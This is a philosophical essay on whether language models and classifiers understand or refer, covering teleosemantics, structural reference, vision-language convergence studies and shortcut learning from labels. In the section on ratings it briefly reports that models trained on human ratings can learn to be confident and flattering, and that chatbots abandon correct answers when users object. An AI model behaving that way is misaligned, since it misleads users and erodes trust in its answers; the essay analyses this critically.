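Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about word prediction alone. There are many more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences. Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, developed internal states that matched the contents of each square. When researchers changed one of these states so that it represented a tile as belonging to the other player, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière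 conclude that these states have the function of tracking the board, because tracking it made the predictions good. But Othello has fixed rules and most writing does not, so they expect prediction alone to produce such functions only in limited domains.

On this account, cameras and robot bodies matter less than Putnam's argument about entry and exit rules would suggest. CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions, is a poor candidate for referential grounding because its training only requires correct matches. In SayCan, a language model breaks a spoken instruction into steps for a robot to carry out, but the robot's successes and failures never alter the language model, so the robot adds nothing to what the model's states are about. The same would be true of the fruit sorter on the conveyor belt unless its weights changed when it pushed the wrong fruit into the crate. In a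 post on the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer systems that learn from images, language and robot movements together, in which some states persist because they help the robot act successfully.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that having content may be a crucial step towards understanding language but is unlikely to be enough for it. They suggest that a language model's states are like cells in the visual cortex, which represent edges without understanding them. In their blog post, they add that a model's contents could be partly or wholly alien if it tracks features that matter for prediction or reward but that people have no concept of. A credit classifier, for example, might have a state whose function is to track something about borrowers that no annotator would recognise as high risk.

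### Sharing a concept of a rash

Patrick Butlin reached a more ambitious conclusion from similar premises in 2021, though Grindrod notes that he has since modified it. Butlin argued that language models such as GPT-3 could not understand human language, but that chatbots might be able to. He thought that a system needs the concept of a rash to understand "I have a rash". To have that concept, it must be able to represent rashes and recombine what it represents. If it can think that its skin is red and that a plant is green, it must also be able to think that its skin is green and the plant is red.

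According to Butlin, GPT-3 could not represent rashes, because its function was to continue a text in a likely way, which requires information only about words. He acknowledges that it answered 64.3% of the questions on a trivia test correctly without any helpful context, but it could have done so by representing that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common, without representing either king. If so, we should also expect such a model to repeat popular misconceptions. Using GPT-3 for medical advice doesn't give it a medical function of the kind that determines what it represents, because that use had no influence on how its makers built it.

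A chatbot built to advise patients has a different function. It has to work out what is wrong with the user and recommend something suitable, so it needs to represent, say, that the user has a red patch on their calf and lives in the tropics. If it gets these facts wrong, its advice will probably be bad. It also needs to recombine its representations, since one user may have a swollen ankle and the next a swollen abdomen.

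The medical chatbot Butlin had in mind has never seen a rash or had a headache. He answered that Putnam and Burge had shown that people can share a concept through a common word while understanding it imperfectly. Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy, presumably understood a great deal of what she read about colours. Philosophers disagree about how words enable people to share concepts, and Butlin argued that chatbots could share them on each of three competing accounts. A system would not need to satisfy all three. We can also apply these accounts to the credit classifier and to a general chatbot trained on people's ratings.

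The first account is deference, a system's disposition to change its use of a word, and of the concept that goes with it, to follow the experts. The credit classifier showed something like this only during training, when it changed whenever an annotator's mark disagreed with its score. Its weights are fixed once training ends, so if the bank adopts a new definition of "high risk", the classifier will go on applying the old one until someone retrains it. It also never had a use of the *word* to correct, since it would have learned the same classification if the label had been "blue".

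A chatbot does better here. Butlin imagined one that calls a felt-tip pen mark a tattoo, is corrected by the user, and then uses the word properly. Chatbots can do this within a conversation. However, some also give up correct answers when a user objects, and a system that accepts corrections from anyone is not deferring to experts. Training on human ratings doesn't obviously fix this, because a rater who prefers one reply to another may know no more than the user and doesn't say which word was wrong.

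On the second account, people share a concept when they treat their own and other people's uses of a word as uses of one word, and so take for granted that all of them are about the same thing. The classifier can't do this, because it never receives the phrase "high risk" as an input and it deals with each file separately. If a user tells a chatbot that she has shingles and then asks whether shingles is contagious, the chatbot will normally connect the two uses with each other and with what it has stored about shingles from other people's writing. This looks like treating these uses as uses of one word, unless doing so requires the chatbot to have a point of view from which they *seem* to be about the same thing.

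The third account is covariation. If you always tell me when you hear a curlew, I can use your reports as an instrument, and my concept will come to track curlews even though I can't recognise one myself. The classifier does best on this test. Its output rises and falls with missed payments and perhaps with the real risk of default. In a medical chatbot, a state that becomes active when users report headaches would track headaches reasonably well, since most patients tell the truth. In a general chatbot, the same state would presumably also become active when someone writes a novel about a man with a headache, so it may track talk of headaches more closely than headaches themselves.

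The classifier arguably passes one test, and the chatbot passes all three to some extent. Passing that test doesn't give the classifier a concept, because it has only two outputs and can't recombine them with anything. The case that the chatbot shares our concepts is much stronger. Butlin regarded shared concepts as a major part of understanding, but held that a system must also be able to make sense of what people say in context.

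### Words with functions of their own

Grindrod doubts that training gives language models the functions that teleosemantics requires for mental content. He imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose expressions are not about anything. The model would presumably become good at predicting that language too, so learning to predict words does not seem to give a model a function that involves the world.

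That shows only that prediction doesn't always produce such a function. A state's function depends on the conditions in which it proved useful. The states in Othello-GPT proved useful because an Othello board had constrained the moves, and the artificial language has no equivalent of that board.

Grindrod finds it odd that training on ratings, a relatively marginal procedure, could determine whether a model's states have content, since models were already impressive before anyone rated their replies. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that being impressive and having content are separate matters, since many simple organisms have states with content. This seems right, as a frog's brain state can be about flies even though frogs are not impressive in the way these models are.

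Grindrod himself proposes that we use theories of how words get their meaning, instead of asking what would give a model's states mental content, because we are interested in these models for what they do with language. His main point is that a speaker uses a linguistic system that already exists, so meaningful speech may require less than meaningful thought.

On Gareth Evans's theory, each name belongs to a practice, a body of information that a community associates with the thing named. Producers deal with the thing itself and can add to the information, while consumers only draw on it, as we all do when we talk about Aristotle. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers in every practice they take part in. If we extend this to "high risk", the producers might be loan officers who see which borrowers have trouble repaying. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in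 the practice, but Grindrod's version leaves this out.

The other theory is the philosopher Ruth Millikan's version of teleosemantics, which she applies to language as well as minds. A bee's dance gets other bees to respond in a certain way because its features correspond to the presence of nectar. Similarly, words survive because speakers and hearers both benefit from how hearers respond to them. On Grindrod's reading, a use of a word is meaningful if the word's function helps to explain why someone or something reproduced it on that occasion. The function doesn't help to explain why an ant traces "Nero" in the sand. Grindrod thinks it does help to explain why a language model outputs the word, because the model has analysed a vast record of how people use it. A model that looks back only one word has picked up too little of that record.

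The programmer who typed "high risk" into the bank's software chose the phrase because of what it does for readers, so on this theory the words on the screen have their usual meaning, even though the credit classifier has not analysed any uses of the phrase.

This is a plausible account of how a machine's words can be meaningful, and it does not depend on the argument about ratings. But, like Lederman and Mahowald's account of copying, it leaves open whether the machine understands those words. Grindrod asks only whether the outputs are meaningful uses of language. Even his answer to that question relies on what the model has learned, since the ant and the one-word model do not use language meaningfully because they lack such learning.

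### Words, ratings or the world

The main difficulty for the teleosemantic view is that training may give a model the function of tracking the labels themselves rather than what they describe. The classifier's loss on the first file would have been the same if the annotator had misread it and the applicant was safe. Training corrected the classifier to match the annotators' marks, whether or not the marks were right, so perhaps its states have the function of tracking annotators' opinions. Similarly, a language model's states might have the function of tracking what people write, and a chatbot's states might have the function of tracking what raters like.

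Suppose judges compare 100 pairs of replies and choose the true one in 90 of them. A state that always favours the true reply would count as right 90 times, and one that always favours the reply the judges believe would count as right all 100 times. If training preserves whatever works best, it should preserve the second state.

A defender can say that every function works through some intermediate result. Natural selection favoured frogs that left offspring, but the frog's state is about flies, because frogs left offspring by catching flies. Perhaps a model similarly wins its judges' approval by tracking the world. But the comparison is not quite fair, because a frog gets no nourishment from swallowing dirt. If a model outputs that Sydney is the capital of Australia and a mistaken judge approves, training adjusts the model exactly as it would for a true answer, because the adjustment depends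 on the judge's choice.

A better reply is that if the judges' ten mistakes were random slips, nothing in the replies would help a model predict them, and the most useful state available would be one that tracks the truth. The judges' other 90 choices also depended on the facts, provided the judges knew them or looked them up. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument is therefore fairly strong where raters are careful and their mistakes have no pattern, but much weaker where the mistakes have one. If raters regularly prefer confident or flattering replies, a model can learn to be confident and flattering, and the states responsible will have persisted because they helped to please people. Coelho Mollo and Millière's simplified example avoids this problem because its judges consider only which reply is more truthful.

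The bank could avoid the problem by training its classifier on whether borrowers repaid their loans. The classifier's states would then plausibly have the function of tracking default. But the answers it learned from would come from the bank's accounts, so the annotators would no longer be needed. If instead "high risk" only means "what this bank's assessors would mark as high risk", the annotators' opinions settle who is high risk, and a classifier that tracks those opinions tracks what the label is about.

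## The view that what is learned inside decides

If a bank can train its classifier on its own repayment records instead of annotators' labels, the annotators may matter only for how their labels change the machine's internal states. On internal accounts of meaning, whether a machine understands "high risk" depends on how those states are organised now. A second machine with the same organisation would understand the phrase equally well, whatever its training. Some defenders of these accounts think this organisation gives a machine only the relations between words, while others think it can also connect the words with things.

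### Knowing what follows from what

Someone who understands "high risk" can tell that a high-risk borrower is not a low-risk one, that the bank will probably charge her more interest, and that paying off her debts should lower her risk. On an inferential account, a system understands an expression by mastering such connections. Søgaard names Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill as defenders of this view. In *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022), they argue that language models acquire the inferential side of meaning but not reference. They don't think the lack of reference rules out meaning, since many words that mean something to us have no obvious referent.

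This account explains why the small credit classifier seems a poor candidate for understanding, since it can infer nothing from its own output. A language model is a much better candidate by this standard.

Søgaard thinks that inferences of this kind require a world model. Even the step from "car" to "vehicle" requires the information that cars are vehicles, and a world model is a broad network of such relations. The network has to cover a good part of everyday life to count as a world model, just as a list needs more than two word pairs to count as an English-German dictionary. People must also be able to recognise some of its relations, such as "is a kind of" or "is near". Language models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they have to guess the rest, and Søgaard argues that a world model makes good guesses possible.

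His definition also covers WordNet, a database that arranges English words by relations such as "is a kind of". But WordNet infers nothing until a person or a program uses it, so to master inferences, a system must use the right network as well as have it.

### Three colours and three unnamed vectors

In papers from 2022 and 2023, Søgaard went further than Piantadosi and Hill, arguing that a world model with a structure similar enough to the world's also gives words reference. For example, the vectors for colour words may lie closer together when the colours are more alike, though the vector for "red" has nothing else in common with the colour.

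Suppose people rate how different three colours look, and the average ratings are 2 for red and orange, 5 for red and blue, and 6 for orange and blue. A language model has a vector for each of the three colour words, but someone has removed the words and called the vectors A, B and C. On a comparable scale, the distance is 5.8 between A and B, 2.1 between B and C, and 4.9 between A and C.

There are six ways to match the vectors to the colours. To see how well a match fits, we compare each distance between vectors with the distance between the matched colours and add up the differences. If A is blue, B is orange and C is red, the differences are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, or 0.4 in total.

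| A | B | C | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | orange | red | 0.4 |
| blue | red | orange | 2.0 |
| orange | blue | red | 6.0 |
| red | blue | orange | 7.6 |
| red | orange | blue | 7.8 |
| orange | red | blue | 7.8 |

The first match is clearly the best, although nobody told us which vector was which. On the structural view, the word behind A is about blue because it has the same place among the words as blue has among the colours.

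The method fails if the arrangement is symmetrical. If all three colours were equally far apart, every match would fit equally well. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) reports a real case, with 20 bilingual models in each condition. Some learned only modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Inside these models, the two languages' structures for the answers overlapped closely, but the same number did not have the same place in both.

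Addition alone can't determine which number is which. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, we can multiply every number by three and all the sums still come out right. For example, 1 + 2 = 3 becomes 3 + 6 = 2, which is correct on that clock. In other conditions the models had further relations to learn, and how well the numbers lined up depended on which ones. The paper hypothesizes that corresponding things are more likely to line up when the relations rule out such swaps, and adds that the real world supplies many more relations than addition does.

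### Newman's objection

The mathematician Max Newman raised a more general problem in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell's theory of perception. He argued that structure alone is too easy to find, because any large enough collection has *some* relation with the structure we want.

If we define the "gap" between a penny and a nickel as 2, between the penny and a dime as 5, and between the nickel and the dime as 6, the three coins have exactly the same structure as the three colours. Vector A then matches the dime as well as it matches blue. The gap is an artificial relation, but someone who appeals only to structure has no grounds for rejecting it.

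Søgaard answers Newman in a footnote, but not all of his answer succeeds. He points out that the distance between a model's vectors is measured in a fixed way, based on the angle between them. That prevents us from making up distances for the vectors, but Newman made up distances for the coins. Søgaard also says that objections to exact matches don't apply because world models match the world only roughly, but a rough match is even easier to find than an exact one.

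His remaining point, that the relations in a world model have to be ones people recognise, is much better. People can judge how different two colours look without knowing anything about the model, whereas the gap between the coins is an arbitrary list of numbers. This requirement excludes the coins, but it also means that structure alone no longer settles reference, because something else has to determine which relations count.

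Once that is settled, there may be very little choice left. An old argument from cryptography supports this. If a cipher replaces each letter with another, the message "XQ" could mean "at", "in" or "so". But if the key is much shorter than the message, a message of several pages almost never has two sensible readings. If the key can be as long as the message, we can choose one that produces any text of that length. Newman's gap resembles a long key, because it needs a separate entry for every pair of coins. A relation such as visual difference, chosen before anyone looks at the vectors, is more like a short key.

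I think this largely answers Newman's objection if the question is what someone could work out from a language model's vectors. It helps less with whether the model understands, because an encrypted letter may have only one sensible reading even though the paper it is written on doesn't understand it.

### A match that explains success

Søgaard discusses the theory in the philosopher Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), which requires more than a match between the relations among a system's states and the relations among things. The system's behaviour must be systematically sensitive to the relations among its states, and the corresponding relations among things must matter to the system. The correspondence must also play an "unmediated" part in explaining the system's success.

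A damp patch on a wall may happen to have the same shape as a coastline, just as a sailor's chart does. But the sailor steers by the distances on the chart, and their match with the real distances explains why the boat misses the rocks. Shea's requirement also rules out the coins as what the model's vectors represent, because their match with the vectors explains nothing the model does. A match with the colours might explain why the model correctly answers that orange looks more like red than like blue.

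Søgaard argues that language models meet the requirement. They use the relations among their vectors to draw inferences, including analogies. Several studies also found that models perform better when their structure is closer to that of another language or a knowledge base. This evidence is relevant, but better training might improve both structure and performance without the structure explaining the performance.

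The word "unmediated" is also a problem. The vectors for colour words might help a model because they match the colours, or because they match the way people write about colours. Frances Egan, another philosopher, objects that the choice of which explanation to call unmediated seems to depend on what we find simple, which is a poor basis for a theory of what states are about. She prefers to rely on a system's proper functions, which leads back to teleosemantics.

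### Translating without a dictionary

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, tried something like the colour puzzle on a much larger scale. They used embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. Two such models usually give the same text completely different vectors. Jha and colleagues wanted to translate one model's vectors into the other's without any example pairs of vectors from the same text.

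They trained a separate translator for each pair of models, using a million vectors from each. The two sets of vectors came from different texts. Training pushed the translator towards three main goals:

- A second network, trained to tell translated vectors from real ones, should be unable to do so.
- A vector translated into the other model's space and back should end up where it started.
- Vectors that were close together before translation should be close together afterwards, and the same for those far apart.

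Jha and colleagues tested a translator by giving it one model's vector for a new text and finding the closest match to its output among the other model's vectors for 8,192 texts. Between five text-only models, the closest match was the right text in 82% to 100% of cases, depending on the pair and the direction. The results between three of the models are less impressive, because those models shared a base network and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. For the other pairs, untranslated vectors did no better than chance.

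The method depended on the relations among the vectors. When Jha and colleagues removed the goal of preserving distances, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91% to zero, although removing other parts of the method was just as damaging. Accuracy also depended on the amount of data, as the comparison with ciphers would suggest. It was 1% with 10,000 vectors from one of the two models and 81% with 50,000.

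The method has clear limits. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result. Accuracy ranged from 1% to 100% on medical records, which were unlike the training texts, and from about zero to 72% when one of the models was CLIP, the picture-and-caption model. Jha and colleagues claim a universal structure only for models with the same training objective and kind of data.

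Researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries from models trained on text in two languages, without using any translated examples. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only relations between words, and so takes it as evidence that they learn reference. That doesn't seem right. If "car" is related to "vehicle" and "wheel" much as "Auto" is to "Fahrzeug" and "Rad", a program could pair the words using those relations alone. The results are good evidence that models acquire a rich inferential structure, but not that this structure connects words to anything outside language.

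### Do words and pictures have the same neighbours?

Comparisons between language models and vision models are more relevant, because a vision model's data comes from things in front of a camera. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that more capable models have more similar representations. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Several papers tested it in 2026, with mixed results.

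A common test uses 1,024 captioned pictures. For each picture, researchers find the ten others that a vision model places closest to it. They then find the ten captions that a language model places closest to the picture's own caption, and count how many belong to those ten pictures. About 1% would match by chance.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that other measures of similarity can be misleading. Some give larger models higher scores even when the two sets of vectors are unrelated. Comparing every layer of one model with every layer of another and reporting the best result also favours models with more layers. To correct for this, they shuffled the captions many times to break up the pairs, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced.

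They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one measure of overall structure, but stayed near 0.85 when agreement was measured by shared neighbours. The models increasingly agreed about which items were neighbours, but not about how far apart the items were.

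This damages the structural view less than one might expect. In the colour puzzle, C is the nearest vector to both A and B, and B is the nearest to C. Red is the nearest colour to both blue and orange, and orange is the nearest to red. We can therefore match C with red, B with orange and A with blue without knowing any exact distances.

A more serious worry is that the models may agree only roughly about which items are neighbours. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that as the collection of pictures grew towards a million, agreement between vision and language models about the single nearest neighbour fell 50-fold, while agreement between models of the same kind fell at most twofold. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a spaniel may be any other dog. In a very large one, it will probably be another spaniel in a similar pose, and the models may no longer agree. The paper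 concludes that the earlier results are consistent with agreement about broad categories rather than fine detail.

The quality of the captions also matters. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared 21 language models with a vision model. The correlation between a language model's score on a test of general knowledge and its agreement with the vision model was 0.46 with short, noisy captions from Wikipedia and 0.66 with detailed descriptions written by people. It was still 0.59 after another model shortened those descriptions to about a tenth of their length, so detail alone doesn't explain the difference. Mathematical ability did not correlate significantly with agreement.

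With good captions, the best pairs of separately trained vision and language models shared just over 30% of their neighbours, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. This is well above chance but far short of a common representation of reality. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) adds that what two models seem to share depends on the test we use to compare them. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers have not agreed on what the models are supposed to be converging on.

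These tests also start with the right pairs of pictures and captions. They show that the two structures overlap, but not that the overlap is detailed enough to find the pairs from scratch, as in the colour puzzle.

Even a perfect match would connect a language model only with another representation. Søgaard accepts this and distinguishes *weak* referential semantics, a connection with some representation of the world, from *strong* referential semantics, a connection with the world itself. He claims to have evidence only for the weak kind. The match links "strawberry" to a vision model's vector for strawberries, but that vector is about strawberries partly because light from real ones reached a camera. So connecting a language model with the world in this way still seems to rely on causes outside the model.

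### Does meaning explain what the model does?

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, also thinks that whether a machine understands depends on what happens inside it, but doubts that current models understand. She proposes the Functioning Criterion, which says that a system understands only if what its states mean helps to causally explain its behaviour. A link to labellers could not meet this condition by itself, because it could exist without affecting how the machine works.

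Titus grants that language models *carry* information about meaning, in the sense that their internal states correlate with it. But she offers a simpler explanation of their success, which she calls the Statistical Hypothesis. Because people use words meaningfully and systematically, which words occur together correlates strongly with what they mean. A model that tracks only which words occur together will therefore look as though it tracks meaning.

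One of Titus's examples is a well-known puzzle about judgement. People who read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, tend to say that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In 2017, Sudeep Bhatia found that three early word-vector models made the same mistake by placing the description closer to "feminist bank teller" than to "bank teller". He suggested that similar vectors might underlie the human judgement. Titus replies that descriptions like Linda's often occur near the word "feminist", and that this is enough to explain the result without supposing that the models represent what a feminist is.

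One could respond that tracking such patterns *is* understanding. Titus thinks this would make our own understanding an illusion, since we think we are sensitive to feminists and bank tellers, not just to the words for them.

Titus takes more seriously the reply that learning to predict text has made models sensitive to meaning. To test this, researchers can propose a causal model of what a network does, find internal states that correspond to the causal model's parts, and change those states to see whether the output changes as predicted. Titus discusses a study that tried this on BERT, an earlier language model, with some success. But that version of BERT had also been trained on sentences that people had labelled to teach it the structure the researchers were looking for. She concludes that the study doesn't show what prediction alone can produce. The study does suggest, though, that people's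 labels can matter by changing how a machine works.

She is also unimpressed by training on people's ratings of replies. InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT trained in this way, was about twice as truthful as GPT-3 on one test, but nearly all the improvement came from uninformative answers such as "I have no comment".

The Statistical Hypothesis is convincing for the early word vectors in the Linda study. It is less clearly the simpler explanation for a large language model, because knowing that the model tracks which words occur together doesn't tell us which of countless possible patterns it uses. An internal representation of the board seems to explain Othello-GPT's altered predictions better than the frequency of moves does. Titus can reply that language has no board, and that someone would need to show the same for ordinary words. She claims only that the evidence so far gives little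 reason to credit models with understanding, not that she has proved they lack it.

### Colours and names

Søgaard (2025) concludes that language models have both inferential and referential semantics, and that internal structure and outside causes both contribute to reference. He rejects a purely causal view partly because it would attribute understanding to models that had learned almost nothing. He also argues against it from random starting weights and identical copies. But he thinks the case against outside causes is not strong enough to exclude them.

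He contrasts colour words with proper names. Colours have a rich pattern of similarities, which is why structure can pick out blue. But nothing in the head of Kripke's speaker separates Feynman from Gell-Mann, so the causal chain has to determine which of them the name refers to.

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* combines the two factors differently. It points out that a causal chain doesn't explain how a model distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas in a given conversation. On its account, people's use of words leaves relations in text, and training turns these into numerical relations inside the model. It holds that a model can inherit reference only through these numerical relations, which would make structure matter for names too.

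The mixed view is plausible, but Søgaard doesn't explain what happens when the two factors conflict. Suppose poor training leaves a model's vector for "red" where orange should be. If structure determines reference, the model's "red" refers to orange, and the model has made no mistake. If the causal chain determines it, "red" still refers to red, and the model understands the colour poorly. The second description seems better because it explains what further training would correct. This suggests that the causal chain may determine what even a colour word refers to, while structure determines how well the model understands it.

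"High risk" partly resembles both of Søgaard's examples. Its relations to default, debt and interest distinguish it from most other phrases, and a language model can learn them from text. But a bank also has to decide how likely default must be before a borrower counts as high risk. Two banks could set different thresholds without changing the phrase's general relations, so a model that had learned only those relations could not identify which borrowers either bank meant.

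## What trained models take from human labels

A bank can define "high risk" as a probability of default above a certain threshold, and its annotators can apply that threshold to thousands of files. A classifier trained on those files may instead reproduce the annotators' habits, including bad ones, or respond to a feature that happened to correlate with their labels. Researchers have studied this by altering labels, examples or training methods and then testing the trained models. Such tests can show what a model responds to, but it is harder to establish what its output is *about*, because several things may regularly cause the same output.

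### Three readings of one output

On the simplest causal theory of thought, a mental symbol is about dogs because dogs cause it. But a fox seen from far away on a dark night may cause the same symbol. We want to call this a mistake, as we do when the frog snaps at dirt, but a critic can ask why the symbol isn't about *dogs or foxes*. This is the disjunction problem, and its best-known form comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor in 1984, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*.

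A classifier's output "high risk" raises the same problem, because it could track people who will default, people the annotators judged risky, or people who live in a few poorer districts of town. The made-up figures in this table describe 100 people who all received loans, so the bank later found out who defaulted. Annotators had marked every file beforehand.

| Defaulted | Marked "high risk" by annotators | Lives in the districts | People |
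|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 18 |
| yes | yes | no | 4 |
| yes | no | yes | 2 |
| yes | no | no | 4 |
| no | yes | yes | 6 |
| no | yes | no | 2 |
| no | no | yes | 4 |
| no | no | no | 60 |

Of the 100 people, 18 have all three properties and 60 have none, so the properties coincide for 78. Suppose the classifier outputs "high risk" for exactly the 30 people who live in the districts. It then agrees with the annotators on 88 people and with the repayment record on 82, while the annotators agree with the record on 86. Based on these totals, the classifier seems to assess risk almost as well as the annotators.

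The useful cases are the 12 people whose mark and address conflict. The annotators marked six people who live outside the districts and left six residents unmarked. A classifier that had learned their judgement perfectly would agree with them about all 12, but this one disagrees about all 12. To distinguish a classifier that follows the annotators from one that predicts default, the bank should look at the 14 people the annotators got wrong, who are six unmarked people who defaulted and eight marked people who repaid.

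### Can a causal theory choose?

These cases would show which property the output follows, but not that the output is about that property. If a classifier follows addresses, its output might still be about risk and often be mistaken. Philosophers have proposed several ways to identify which cause determines what a symbol is about.

According to Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999), a symbol refers to the kind of thing that causes it most efficiently, meaning on the largest share of encounters. If one kind causes the symbol on four of six encounters and another on three of three, the symbol refers to the second kind, even though the first has caused it more often. Our classifier outputs "high risk" for 20 of the 28 people who defaulted (71%), 24 of the 30 whom the annotators marked (80%), and all 30 residents of the districts. By this measure, its output is about living in the districts,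 so it has never made a mistake. Rupert meant his theory only for natural kinds such as dogs, so he is not committed to this result. But it shows what can go wrong when we use the most efficient cause to determine what an output is about.

Fodor proposed that foxes cause the "dog" symbol only because dogs do. If dogs stopped causing it, foxes would stop too, but dogs could go on causing it without foxes. Fodor requires this dependence to hold at a single time, so it isn't enough that, during training, addresses came to affect the classifier only through their connection with the annotators' marks. Once the developers have fixed the weights, an address in the districts will produce "high risk" even if nobody there ever defaults again. The output might not even be about where people live, since a typing error in the address field changes it and moving house without telling the bank does not.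 The same difficulty arises for perception, because dogs affect us only through patterns on the retina, sounds in the ear and so on.

On Fred Dretske's account, a teacher trains a creature until its symbol has the function of responding to dogs, and if a fox causes the symbol after this learning period, the creature has made a mistake. One objection is that people never clearly stop learning, though this matters less for classifiers, since developers usually stop training them on a particular day. Fodor's deeper objection is that a fox would also have caused the symbol just before training ended, so perhaps the creature had learned to respond to *dogs or foxes*. A causal theory can't answer that the teacher meant dogs, because it is supposed to explain how thoughts, including the teacher's, come to be about things.

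A less ambitious theory of machine labels takes the annotators' thoughts for granted. On this theory, "high risk" is about what the annotators meant to mark, as in the version of anchoring that overlooks Pat's mistakes. It follows, as most of us want, that the classifier is wrong about safe borrowers in the districts. But this follows whether the classifier has learned a great deal about lending or only a list of addresses.

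### Labels with nothing to learn

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several standard image networks on labels that contained no information about the images. They used CIFAR10, a standard collection of photographs in ten categories, and gave every photograph a random label.

Zhang and colleagues trained a network on photographs with randomly assigned labels. It learned to give the assigned label for 100% of the training photographs, but labelled only 9.78% of new photographs correctly, about the rate expected from guessing. When they trained the same network on the true labels, it again reached 100% in training, and labelled 85.75% of new photographs correctly. The networks could fit random labels even when the researchers replaced the photographs with random pixels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network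 reproduced about 95% of a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories.

Only the new photographs distinguished the two networks, so a perfect match with the training labels is very weak evidence about what a network has learned. Such a network may have done little more than store a list, like the LOOK-UP program for falling objects.

The experiment shows less about the role of labellers, because randomizing the labels removed the usual connection with people as well as the pattern in the data. Nobody had used the word "frog" to describe a picture that received that label by chance. The experiment therefore can't show what a good connection would contribute by itself. It does show that training on labels can change a network's weights in the usual way, and even lead it to reproduce the labels perfectly, without teaching it anything about the things the labels name.

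Some of what a network learns from a labelled picture comes from the picture, whatever the label is. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports experiments in which networks trained first on random labels and then on new photographs. The earlier training sometimes helped with the new task and sometimes hurt, depending on the conditions. The networks had learned properties of the photographs that could be useful later, but their last layers could become too specialised.

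More recent work treats the original result as a puzzle about why networks do so well with true labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a network that can fit random labels is evidently not limited to simple rules. So although fairly simple rules tend to carry over to new cases, a restriction to such rules can't explain why the network generalises well when the labels are true. Something about training and the data must favour rules that carry over, even though the network could have stored a list of the labels.

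### Do models repeat their labellers' mistakes?

Real labels usually lie between these extremes, with most right and some wrong. Zhang and colleagues also replaced only a proportion of the CIFAR10 labels at random. The networks reproduced every label they had trained on, including the wrong ones. Their performance on new photographs got steadily worse as the proportion of random labels rose, but it did not collapse at once, so they had still learned something from the correct labels.

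Suppose there are 1,000 photographs of cats, all labelled "cat", and each has a 20% chance of having its label replaced by one drawn at random from ten possible labels, including "cat". On average, 820 will still be labelled "cat", and each of the other nine labels will appear on only 20. "Cat" is by far the most common label for these pictures, so a network can label a new photograph of a cat correctly even if it has memorised all 180 mistakes.

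The annotators in the table made a different kind of mistake. They marked six of the ten people in the districts who repaid their loans "high risk", but only two of the 62 people elsewhere who repaid. A classifier trained on thousands of similar marks would match its labels better if it repeated this mistake with new applicants from the districts. Correcting the mistake would require information beyond the marks, such as the repayment records.

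Labellers' mistakes matter most when they follow a pattern, as when raters prefer flattering replies. This complicates the idea that a classifier inherits the labellers' meaning. If it learns their mistakes along with their correct judgements, its output may closely match the labels they wrote but poorly reflect what they meant.

### The right label for the wrong reason

A model can also go wrong when every label is correct. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore have sorted the pictures by shape, by location, or by counting white pixels.

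The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the stars and moons around, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned to use location. They call a rule like this a shortcut, meaning that it works on test data like the training data but fails when conditions change. The network couldn't have learned from the labels that people cared about shape, since all three rules matched the labels equally well. Its design also mattered, because a convolutional network, another common type, could not have used this shortcut.

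The same thing happens with real data. One network learned to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals, but did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than at others. Networks that recognise cows on grass may fail to recognise them on a beach. Animals take shortcuts as well. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by telling colours apart but were actually smelling the paint.

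The main views of reference disagree about the X-ray network. Suppose doctors who knew what pneumonia was supplied its labels. If the labellers' meaning determines what the output is about, the output is about pneumonia and the network often gets it wrong. If the output is about its main cause, it may be about the hospital. On a teleosemantic view, the internal states that identify hospitals may have that function, because identifying hospitals helped the network match its labels. The experiment can't establish which theory of reference is right, but whichever is, a network that responds mainly to the hospital seems to have learned very little about pneumonia.

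These findings are from 2020 and earlier, but networks still learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) describes shortcut learning as one of the most chronic problems of deep learning. It reports that in real data, shortcuts tend to predict the labels less well than the intended features but are more readily available to a network. In lending, an address might be such a shortcut, because it is a single entry in a file, while a payment pattern is spread over years of records.

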